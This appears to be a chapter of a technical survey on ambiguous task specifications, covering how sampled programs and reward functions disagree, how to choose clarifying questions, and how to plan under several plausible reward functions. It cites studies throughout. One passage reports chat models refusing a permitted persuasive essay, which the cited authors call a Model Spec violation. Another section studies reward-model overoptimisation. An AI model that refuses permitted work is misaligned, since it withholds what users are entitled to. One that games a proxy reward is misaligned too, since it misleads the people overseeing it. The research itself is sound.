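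SpecFix rewrites requests automatically. It samples 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and checks each group against the worked examples. It picks the largest group that passes. If none pass, it repairs a program until that program passes. It then has the language model make a small change to the request that favours the chosen behaviour over the others.

Jia and colleagues also tested the two aims of this process separately, using GPT-4o on a standard set of 164 problems. The percentages are increases relative to the original success rate of 82.0%:

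| Aim of the rewriting | Increase in success rate |
|---|---|
| Make the programs agree with each other | 0.9% |
| Make the programs match the worked examples | 4.2% |
| Both | 6.8% |

Making the programs agree achieved little by itself, because they could all agree on something the author didn't mean. Likewise, if a designer rewrote the parcel task until all 20 robots followed one plan, that plan might still not be the one the designer intended.

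The rewritten requests also help to separate unclear wording from a model's own misreading. If the wording was at fault, clarifying it should help every model. Jia and colleagues gave requests rewritten by one model to two others, and the success rate on those requests rose by 9.6% on average. It rose in nine of the 12 combinations of models and problem sets and fell in three. When the model that rewrote the requests also wrote the programs, the average rise was 33.7%. The wording was part of the problem, but much of the benefit seems to have been specific to one model. Some of the gap may be because the other models often did better on the original requests and had less room to improve.

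Chat models show a similar pattern. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this violated the Model Spec, which at the time told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The models hardly disagreed, so a search for disagreement would have missed the case.

Asking for different readings in a single answer, instead of sampling the same request many times, can reduce this risk. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a language model to list several interpretations with an answer to each, so the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. For ambiguous questions, the training reward is the share of the known valid answers that the list covers. This training encourages a model to mention the second reading of "repeating connections", even if it would never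 choose that reading for its own program.

### Disagreement without ambiguity

Conversely, programs often disagree when the request is clear. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured how often this happens with a benchmark called Orchid. They had a language model write four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks. One version might use a word with two meanings, and another might leave out a detail. People checked all the versions for 328 of the tasks. Comparing the results for each ambiguous version with those for the clear original shows the effect of the wording.

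They sampled five programs per request from each model and calculated the conflict rate, the share of pairs of programs that differ on at least one test. These are the rates on the 328 checked tasks, half of which come from a benchmark of short functions and half from a harder one:

| Source of the programs | Short functions, clear | Short functions, ambiguous | Harder tasks, clear | Harder tasks, ambiguous |
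|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| All models together | 30.6% | 36.5% | 51.0% | 57.3% |

Ambiguity clearly increases disagreement for most models. But GPT-4's programs conflicted half as often on clear short functions as on ambiguous ones, so a conflict alone is weak evidence of ambiguity. If half of a designer's tasks are ambiguous, a conflict between two GPT-4 programs for the same task raises the probability that the task is ambiguous from 50% to 67%, by Bayes' rule. If only a fifth are ambiguous, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, so the task is still more likely to be clear.

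Pooling programs from all the models weakens the evidence further. On the harder tasks, a conflict would then raise the probability only from 50% to 53%. Using several models helps find unusual readings, but it also adds each model's mistakes. CodeLlama, the weakest model here, made so many errors on the harder tasks that ambiguity had no visible effect.

Some of the requests treated as clear may have been ambiguous, though. They came from standard benchmarks, and Jia and colleagues found ambiguous requests in one of those. Yang, Hu and colleagues also removed worked examples from the requests, which may have made some less clear. Part of the 14.1% could therefore come from real ambiguity. On the other hand, pairs of programs that fail the same tests in different ways don't count as conflicts, which lowers the rates.

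The models date from 2023 to January 2025. Current models make fewer coding errors, so their programs probably conflict less on clear requests, and a conflict is probably stronger evidence that the intent is unsettled. A designer can check how often their own model's programs conflict on a clear request by also sampling from a version of the task with every number specified. If the conflict rate is 5% for the fully specified parcel task and 58% for the original, coding errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the original's conflicts.

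Yang, Hu and colleagues also asked models directly whether each request was ambiguous, and about half of the requests that the models called ambiguous were the clear originals. Since half of the requests in the test were ambiguous, a model that called everything ambiguous would do about as well. On one set of harder tasks, Claude 3.5 identified every ambiguous request, but its precision of 50.3% implies that it also called about 99% of the clear ones ambiguous.

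When models did notice an ambiguity, they often couldn't locate it. Claude 3.5 recognised 98% of the requests with ambiguous grammar in the harder set as unclear, but it identified the ambiguous phrase or offered sensible interpretations in only 25%. ClarifyGPT compares programs that behave differently, which gives the model something concrete to ask about. Choosing the best question is a separate problem, which *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) treats as learning the intent from as few answers as possible.

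### Why samples can't replace people

Even if a designer uses an excellent model and has ruled out errors, a 12–5–3 split among 20 samples may not mean that most people prefer plan P. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against treating such samples as a survey, based on judgements about which of two chat answers is better.

Buyl and colleagues compare people who judge which of two answers is better with judges in court, who have to use discretion when legal principles conflict or don't apply. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured. The result is a consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, a conflict if some principles favour each answer, and indifference if none favours either.

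The principles conflicted for 15% to 20% of the pairs in two public data sets. Buyl and colleagues used the principles that won in these cases to rank all of them by the priority people gave them, much as chess ratings rank players by their results. They did the same for language models and compared the rankings by distance, the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a distance of 0%, and random ones would average 50%.

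| Compared with the human ranking | Anthropic's data set | Peking University's data set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on that data set by Buyl and colleagues | 14–21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

On Anthropic's data set, DeepSeek-V3's priorities were no closer to the human ones than a random order. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also had fairly similar priorities to one another. All three mostly put support for democracy, respect for human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top, while the people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. A designer who sampled from all three models might therefore see broad agreement on an order of priorities that the people didn't share.

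People's judgements also depended on what they were asked. In the Peking University data set, annotators judged which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking from the safety judgements differed from the overall ranking by 32%, more than GPT-4o's ranking did. So a designer who asks people about a robot's safety shouldn't assume that their responses show what they want overall.

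Human answers also contain a lot of noise. Even when there was a consensus among the principles, people chose the opposite answer 29% of the time in Anthropic's data set and 14% of the time in the other data set. Some of these choices may reflect something the 21 principles leave out, or mistakes by GPT-4o, which judged which answer each principle favoured. But some are probably careless, which is another reason to ask people the same question twice before concluding that they want different things.

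Buyl and colleagues treat all the labels in a data set as if they came from one person, so they don't measure how much individuals disagree. They argue that models' judgements are less diverse than people's, but their experiment doesn't test that claim. It does show that models' priorities can differ from those of the people they are supposed to represent, so counting a model's samples is an unreliable way to survey those people. To learn whether the depot manager and the person who handles complaints want different things, the designer has to ask both of them.

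### The missing test on reward functions

These findings concern programs and chat answers, except for those on the reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether disagreement among agents trained on different reward functions shows that the task statement is unclear.

The closest work is *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns reward functions for a robot from demonstrations and short instructions. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous by leaving out a part, as in "Stay close", which doesn't say to what, or "Table", which doesn't say what to do about the table. A language model then used a demonstration to suggest what the full instruction might be, and its suggestions included the right one 76.4% of the time.

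The model made only 1.12 suggestions on average. If it always made at least one, it made more than one in at most 12% of cases. The right instruction was missing in about 24% of cases, so in roughly half of those or more, the model must have offered a single wrong suggestion. A designer looking for disagreement would have found none, as with the 20 programs that all misread "repeating connections". In many of the remaining cases, the demonstration may have ruled out the other readings, so a single suggestion isn't always a bad sign.

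A direct test could follow Orchid's design. Researchers would write pairs of task statements, one clear and one ambiguous, for the same environment. They would sample reward functions for both, train several agents on each function, and compare how much behaviour varies between functions beyond the random variation between training runs. Some of the statements should come from people who haven't decided what they want, or from groups whose members disagree. The code benchmarks can't include such cases, because each problem comes with tests that fix the right answer in advance.

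## Choosing questions for the person who set the task

Suppose the designer has ruled out coding errors and still has three candidates, $k = 5$, $10$ and $20$, which lead to three different plans in the new building. The person who set the task can say which is right, but probably won't answer fifty questions about parcels. So each question should remove as much uncertainty as possible and be one the person can answer reliably.

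### Expected information gain

The semantic entropy formula can also measure the designer's uncertainty about which candidate the person wants. Let $H(R)$ be the entropy when each $p_i$ is the probability that the person wants candidate $i$. With base-2 logarithms, $H(R)$ is in bits, and one bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

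The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer $a$:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(R) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(R \mid q, a)$$

The question "Would you accept one damaged parcel to save 12 minutes?" is a choice between plans P and Q. Someone with $k = 5$ or $k = 10$ would say yes, and someone with $k = 20$ would say no. A "no" has a probability of one third and leaves no uncertainty, while a "yes" has a probability of two thirds and leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected information gain is therefore $1.58 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 0.92$ bits.

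After a "yes", the designer can ask "Would you accept two more damaged parcels to save another 13 minutes?" This question compares Q with S and distinguishes between the remaining candidates, because only someone with $k = 5$ would agree. Asking "Do you want the parcels to arrive undamaged?" would not help, because the answer would be the same under all three candidates.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* proves that when all candidates are equally likely, the best question with a given number of answers splits them into equal groups. A yes/no question can at best halve the set, so finding the right one among 300 candidates that all behave differently would take at least nine such questions. Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. Showing the person all three plans and asking for the best one would provide the full 1.58 bits in one question, but people are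 unlikely to want to study 300 plans.

### Allowing for unreliable answers

These figures assume that the person never makes a mistake. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use an equivalent formula that makes it easy to allow for mistakes:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(a \mid q) - \sum_i p_i\, H(a \mid q, R_i)$$

The first term is the designer's uncertainty about the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the designer knew the person's reward function, because the person might answer differently on another day. Without the second term, the formula would favour questions that the person answers almost at random.

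For the parcels, suppose the person makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta = 0.5$. The three possible comparisons then have different gains:

| Question | Gain with perfect answers | Gain with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q? | 0.92 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Q or S? | 0.92 bits | 0.57 bits |
| P or S? | 0.92 bits | 0.79 bits |

P and Q differ by 2 points when $k = 10$, so a person with that value would pick the wrong one 27% of the time. P and S differ by at least 5 points under every candidate. A designer who expects mistakes should therefore first ask the person to choose between P and S, although all three questions would look equally good if people made no mistakes.

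### What selected questions gained

Mindermann and colleagues built on inverse reward design. A written reward function mostly shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, so the researchers also ask about behaviour the designer would reject.

In their example, Alice wants a cheap flight but dislikes stopovers and overnight travel. The best flight in the training list is a nonstop one for $7, and her reward function picks it but includes nothing about overnight flights. The system then offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wouldn't want either, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay extra to avoid travelling overnight.

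Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and on a navigation grid, each with 20 features, and allowed 20 questions. They compared selected questions with random ones and with the original method, in which the designer picks the best function from the whole list. The original method learned more from its first question. But after as few as five questions, even random ones with small sets of functions led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. Selected questions did much better than random ones. A program supplied all the answers and made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed, so real designers may gain less.

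*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* applies the same principle to language models. The model samples candidate solutions, writes five questions, works out the answer each candidate implies for each question, and asks the question with the highest gain. One test was a guessing game in which the model had ten yes/no questions to identify an animal. The score runs from 0, when the right animal is missing from the model's ten guesses, to 10, when it comes first. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2 with this method, 4.9 when it wrote one question each time, and 5.1 when it wrote five and chose the one it judged best.

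The researchers also tried weighting the candidate animals by the probability the language model gave them, instead of treating them as equally likely. The score fell to 4.1, the worst of the four methods. This supports giving equal weight to every reading that passes the admission test, however often the model produces it.

The second test was code generation, with four questions per task. A yes/no question asked whether a test case was correct, and an open question asked what the program should output for a given input. These are the shares of generated programs that passed the hidden tests afterwards:

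| Model and tasks | Yes/no, unselected | Yes/no, selected | Open, unselected | Open, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short functions | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short functions | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5, competition problems | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, competition problems | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Selection helped in every row, though hardly at all when the stronger model was used on the easier problems. Again no person took part, and the benchmark's reference program gave the answers instead. A person would also find it harder to work out a program's exact output than to answer yes or no.

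In the animal game, choosing among five possible questions with 20 candidates takes about 125 calls to the language model. For reward functions, training the agents takes the most computation, but the designer has already done this to measure behavioural multiplicity. Comparing thousands of possible questions using the recorded runs then takes little time.

### Using the evidence already available

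Before asking anything, the designer should check whether a demonstration already contains the answer. If the person once drove the robot along plan Q, asking them to choose between P and Q would waste their time.

*Masked IRL*, which uses demonstrations to complete ambiguous instructions, automates this kind of check. Its language model receives the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the instruction is "Stay away" and the demonstration bends away from the table where the shortest path doesn't, the person probably meant the table. The demonstration alone would also be ambiguous, since a curved path might avoid several things at once.

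The language model then marks which parts of the robot's surroundings matter for the clarified instruction. Training penalises the reward model if its output changes when irrelevant parts change. With clear instructions, this approach needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that only fed the instruction into the reward model.

The language model marked the relevant parts less accurately when instructions were ambiguous. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for clear instructions, 0.67 for ambiguous ones and 0.78 after clarification. The system never asks the person anything, so its wrong guesses go straight into training. Asking a question such as "Did you mean the table?" would have caught many of them.

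### Behaviours, reward functions or wordings

A question can offer a choice between two behaviours (e.g. plan P or plan Q), two reward functions (e.g. $k = 10$ or $k = 20$) or two wordings of the task. All three types can have the same calculated information gain, but they require different amounts of work from the person.

Reward functions are the hardest to judge. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, the grid task that many of Booth and colleagues' experts got wrong. They had to pick the function that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs, which they could watch on video. They chose the function that trained better agents only 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance.

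The researchers then showed them each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well the function reproduces the expert's ranking. Success rose to 93%, which the paper reports as a 41% improvement, and to 95% when the researchers added a chart of the two rankings. The participants also reported less mental effort. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's official score, and the researchers didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce a ranking.

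*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. A domain expert had picked the better clip in each of 15 pairs of videos, and the practitioners tried to find weights that agreed with those choices. All 11 could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six practitioners' final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are 18 and 20 points, so the true difference could be much smaller.

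Even with the coefficient, the practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average. A person may not need to do this by hand, because once somebody has compared the clips, a computer can look for weights that fit the comparisons. The researchers then trained reward models directly on a smooth version of the coefficient, and these matched or beat models trained with the standard method on three simulated tasks.

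Mindermann and colleagues give good reasons to search for questions among reward functions. There are far fewer weights than possible runs, and a run that is best under some reward function makes more sense to a viewer than a random one. But the person doesn't have to see the functions, because the designer can find two that lead to different plans and show those plans instead.

A choice between wordings is easier to read than a reward function and covers more situations than a single pair of runs. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to clarify requirements for machines like cars before engineers translate the requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language. One requirement is that if a signal exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds, a second signal will decrease "for the next 30 seconds". It leaves out how much the second signal should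 decrease and when the 30 seconds start.

The system first asks for missing values, such as the size of the decrease. If the requirement still seems ambiguous, a language model writes several formal versions and translates each back into plain English. It compares the translations with the original and asks about where they differ, in this case over when the 30 seconds start. ClarifyGPT asks about differences between sampled programs in much the same way, but this system's translations let people answer without reading formulas.

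On two sets of requirements, the resulting formulas matched 67% and 71% of the reference symbols, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system, which asks no questions. When general-purpose language models ran the same two-stage conversation without the specialised components, the best results were 46% and 55%, so asking questions alone didn't produce the improvement. The people who answered the questions hadn't written the requirements, most of which came from templates or language models, so the experiment tested whether the questions were clear more than whether the answers matched anyone's wishes.

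The designer could offer a choice between two reward functions, worded as "Never break a parcel to save time" and "Break a parcel only if that saves at least ten minutes". The person might accept the first without realising that the robot would then take 40 minutes instead of 28. The designer could make this obvious by showing each plan next to the wording that leads to it.

### Rewriting the statement until interpreters agree

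A designer could also keep editing the task statement until everyone reads it the same way, instead of asking the person. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tried this on rules Anthropic had published for its Claude models. One language model judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with a rule, applying in turn 12 methods of interpretation from American law, such as reading the rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose.

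He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement. A smaller model proposed revisions, and the system kept those that lowered the entropy of the 12 verdicts, which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. They tested the results on 5,000 other conversations:

| Original rule for a response | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
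| Respect privacy and property rights | Don't infringe them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The disagreement nearly disappeared, but the revision changed what the rule requires. A chatbot's recipe for a cake doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters can argue about whether it obeys the original rule. It clearly doesn't condone torture, so it obeys the revised one. Under the revision, a chatbot needn't speak out against torture, and nobody asked whether the rulemaker wanted that. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, so a read-through may not catch such a change. He and colleagues acknowledge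 that agreement doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

They also left the rules unchanged and told five language models to interpret them by the same method. This usually reduced disagreement too, although the best method varied from rule to rule. The equivalent for the parcel task is a general instruction such as "Where this statement is silent, put care before speed."

Rewriting is more useful as a source of questions. If one revision makes all the robots follow plan P and another makes them all follow plan Q, the designer can offer the person a choice between two clear wordings.

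### How well language models ask

A language model could also read the task statement and ask about whatever is unclear. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 419 programming tasks. They deleted one to three necessary details from each task and wrote the question that would recover each one. At each turn, a model could ask one question or write the program.

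When one detail was missing, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the right question 30% of the time. When two were missing, the best model asked both right questions 8% of the time, and when three were missing, almost none found them all. Tasks required 1.6 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, many of them irrelevant.

Being good at programming didn't help much with asking questions. GPT-5 solved the most tasks, 52.5%, when it had the complete requirements, but only 41.1% when it had to ask for the missing details. Extra reasoning time didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask better questions.

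The models did best on missing units and numerical precision. They did badly on missing rules for comparing items, where the best model asked the right question only 12.5% of the time. How many minutes a broken parcel is worth is arguably a rule of this kind. The benchmark counts only the questions its authors expected, so it may have marked some sensible questions as misses, and newer models may do better. Still, a designer who has several trained robots can compare their behaviour directly, and so has little reason to leave the choice of question to a model alone.

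### Questions that mislead

A question can have a high information gain and still not be worth asking. Suppose the candidates are $k = 8$, $10$ and $11$. "Would you accept one damaged parcel to save nine minutes?" gains 0.92 bits, but all three robots follow plan Q whatever the answer is. To avoid such questions, the designer can group the candidates by the plan they lead to and calculate the entropy of the groups. Here there is only one group, so the entropy is zero and no question is needed. The grouping should cover every building where the robot will work, because the answer could change the plan in a building where accepting a damaged parcel saves exactly nine minutes. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* also allows the designer to subtract a penalty from each question's gain, so that a long or tedious question is chosen only if it gains enough extra information.

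People also give answers without understanding the consequences. A pharmacist might answer that damaged parcels are unacceptable, then complain that medicines arrive too late for the afternoon clinic. People may not notice that a 12-minute delay on each of five daily runs adds up to an hour. It helps to state such totals in the question, and to show the person the resulting plan before acting on the answer.

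The designer can also allow for mistaken answers. If a "no" to the original question eliminates $k = 5$ and $k = 10$, one careless reply could rule out what the person wants. Under the error model above, a "no" instead raises the probability of $k = 20$ to 77% and leaves $k = 10$ at 21% and $k = 5$ at 2%, so a few more answers could correct a careless one. "Either is fine" is also informative, because P and Q tie when $k = 12$.

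The worst case is that none of the candidates matches what the person wants. Suppose the person chooses P over Q because Q passes a room of sleeping patients. None of the candidates has a term for noise, so the designer concludes that $k = 20$ and becomes more confident with every similar answer. Mindermann and colleagues saw this effect when they gave simulated designers a reward function with interactions between features but let their method consider only weighted sums. The method became nearly certain of its answer and did badly in new environments. It also can't learn about features missing from the training environment, however many questions it asks, and the original method has the same limitation.

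Information gain can't reveal this problem because it measures only the uncertainty among the listed candidates. Suppose the person has chosen Q over P and Q over S. Only $k = 10$ remains, so every further question has an expected gain of zero. The designer should still ask at least one more, such as whether the person prefers P or S. With $k = 10$ the answer should be P. If the person chooses S, either they made a mistake or their $k$ lies between 6.5 and 8.3, which no candidate covered.

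The designer can also let the person answer "neither" and explain why, or play a video of the run and ask what they disliked. Nobody can calculate the gain from such a question, because the possible answers aren't known in advance, but it gives the person a chance to mention the patients.

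## Acting while several reward functions remain plausible

The person who set the task may not answer, or the robot may have to leave the depot before the answer arrives. The designer then needs a rule for choosing a plan while $k = 5$, $10$ and $20$ all remain plausible, and the usual rules lead to different plans even in the parcel example.

### Three rules for one choice

| Plan | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | Worst return | Average return | Largest regret |
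|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** | 60 | 10 |
| Q | 67 | 62 | 52 | 52 | **60.3** | **8** |
| S | 70 | 55 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 35 |

A designer following the worst-case rule picks P, the plan with the highest minimum return, which earns 60 points whatever the person meant. A designer who wants to minimize worst-case regret compares the largest entry in each plan's row of the regret matrix and picks the plan for which that entry is smallest. This is Q, which never falls more than 8 points short of the best plan. Q also has a slightly higher average return than any other plan.

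The average depends on how probable each reward function is, and a set of plausible functions doesn't include those probabilities. The table assigns each value of $k$ a probability of one third. If $k = 20$ had a probability of 40% and the other two values had 30% each, Q would average 59.5 and the rule would pick P.

Averaging also discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average reward function. For the parcels, that function has $k = 11.7$, so the robot acts as if its designer were sure of that number.

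The regret rule has a different weakness, which is that removing a plan it would not choose can change the plan it does choose. Suppose a locked door blocks the route for plan S. The robot wasn't going to follow S anyway, but S was the best plan for $k = 5$, and without it the largest regret falls to 7 points for P and stays at 8 for Q, so the rule now picks P. Some people consider this change irrational. Others would reply that S showed how much a person in a hurry stood to lose.

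### Rewards on different scales

Now subtract 30 points from every return under $k = 5$, as if that reward function charged a fixed fee for starting a run. A person with $k = 5$ still prefers S to Q and Q to P, by the same margins. But P's worst return falls to 30 and Q's only to 37, so the worst-case rule switches to Q. Other changes that leave every preference intact can also alter the choice:

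| Change to the reward functions | Best worst-case return | Smallest worst-case regret | Highest average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | Q |
| Subtract 30 from every return under k = 5 | Q | Q | Q |
| Subtract 50 from every return under k = 5 | S | Q | Q |
| Double every reward under k = 20 | Q | P | P |

The worst-case rule compares returns under different reward functions. Each function has its own arbitrary zero, so the comparison is meaningless until someone decides how to align the scales. With a fee of 50 points, the rule, which is meant to be cautious, selects the plan that breaks three parcels.

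To remove the problem of the arbitrary zero, the designer can pick a reference plan as a baseline and measure every return relative to that plan's return under the same reward function. Any constant added to or subtracted from all of that function's returns then cancels out. But if the reference is one of the available plans, the worst-case rule keeps it unless another plan is better under every candidate. The robot follows P if P is the reference and S if S is, so the designer should choose a reference that the person would accept as a default. Regret has a built-in baseline, because it compares each plan with the best one under the same reward function, so such constants never change its choice.

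A baseline doesn't correct for multiplying the rewards, as the last row of the table shows. Dividing each regret by the gap between the best and worst plans solves this problem. Q's largest regret is then 30%, compared with 100% for both P and S, however the designer scales the rewards. But this method gives the 10-point gap under $k = 5$ the same importance as the 35-point gap under $k = 20$, and a pharmacist might reasonably object.

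The parcel functions have a better solution because all three deduct one point per minute. A point therefore represents one minute in each function, and $k$ is the number of minutes that an undamaged parcel is worth. This makes the original table meaningful as long as a minute matters equally to everyone the robot might be working for. Reward functions with different structures may not share a unit, in which case somebody has to choose one.

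### Early experiments with cautious robots

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid based on their story of Alice, a designer who forgets about lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. The robot inferred which reward functions were consistent with the one Alice had written, drew a sample of them, and planned for the worst function in the sample. Because training left the reward for lava undetermined, some sampled functions penalised lava heavily, so the robot avoided it.

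Another version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the written function literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The hardest version had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements per square. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one, but it did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and might classify it as the target.

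This approach requires solving the scale problem, so the paper compares three baselines: the robot's starting state, the average behaviour in training, and the other routes available on the map. The training baseline did best, which the paper attributes to the similarity between the training and test maps. With the starting state as the baseline, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

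They also found it safer to take the worst case at each step than once for the whole route. If one sampled function penalises lava and another penalises ice, a robot that takes the worst case at each step avoids both, even if no single function in the sample penalises both. This made the method less sensitive to gaps in the sample, but more cautious.

A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would ultimately matter more than caution.

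The following year, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* used the same kind of inference to make reward functions easier to write. Participants adjusted sliders to set the weights, either separately for each environment or once for all of them. Thirty people did this for a grid world and 60 for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Setting the weights separately for each environment took 51.4% less time on average, and the combined result had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

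Part of that improvement could have come from treating the written functions as evidence, so the researchers also treated the jointly designed functions as evidence, and separate design still performed better. Its advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features and largely disappeared when each contained two or all five.

The robots planned with the average of the inferred reward functions, so they ignored any remaining uncertainty. The participants saw the desired route before they started, so the study shows that people can translate a known behaviour into numbers more easily one environment at a time. It doesn't test what happens when people haven't decided between P and Q.

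### Ensembles of reward models

Most recent work on these rules concerns language models, where the candidates are reward models trained on the same comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five of them and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

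$$R_{\text{penalised}} = \bar{R} - \lambda \, \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_5)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A much larger reward model played the part of the person. Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the small models' scores while the large model's score falls.

In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble picked one. All three methods improved the result by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators, the improvement was about 75%. Only averaging led to overoptimisation in this noisier test.

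With reinforcement learning, optimising the lowest score or the penalised average reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large to do the same, which noticeably lowered performance. Coste and colleagues warn that the lowest score can be too conservative, though in these experiments it did at least as well as a single reward model.

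The scale problem applies here too. Comparisons between answers show only which answer is better, so a reward model can add any constant to its scores. To measure how much this matters, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2026), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way and scored pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 20. Adding a constant to both scores affects the variance of a single score but not the variance of the difference between them.

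| Type of question | Median variance of the preferred answer's score | Median variance of the difference between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On reasoning questions, the models gave quite different scores, but the score differences between answers were almost exactly the same for each model. If one model scores everything lower than the others, a designer who takes the lowest score without first aligning the scales is using only that model.

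### Penalising uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues then looked for the training method least likely to leave a language model worse than it started. Their theory assumes that each score is a true reward plus normally distributed noise. If training makes only a small change, the safest direction comes from centring each score and dividing it by its variance:

$$S(y) = \frac{R(y) - c}{\sigma^2(y)}$$

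$R(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\sigma^2(y)$ is its variance across the ensemble, and $c$ is an average of the scores that gives more weight to the reliable ones. This simple form ignores correlations between the errors in different scores. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Score | Variance | Score minus 0.1 × variance | Centred score divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
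| A | 8 | 16 | 6.4 | 0.18 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.91 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | −1.09 |

Subtracting a penalty keeps A first, but dividing by the variance makes training favour B about five times as strongly as A, because B's score is much more reliable.

The experiments show a similar contrast. The table gives the chance that training made a model worse, as judged by a separate reward model, for the smallest and largest changes that the researchers allowed:

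| Training reward | Pythia-1.4B, small change | Pythia-1.4B, large change | Qwen2.5-7B, small change | Qwen2.5-7B, large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Centred score divided by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

The variance penalty, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, made almost no difference here. The two results are compatible because Coste and colleagues measured the quality of the final answers, whereas Banerjee and colleagues counted how often training did harm. A method can do well on the second measure by improving the model only slightly.

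The guarantee no longer holds once training changes the model so much that some answers reach zero probability. In simulations with changes 200 times the safe size, the theory's recommended method was riskier than the ordinary method in one problem out of 20.

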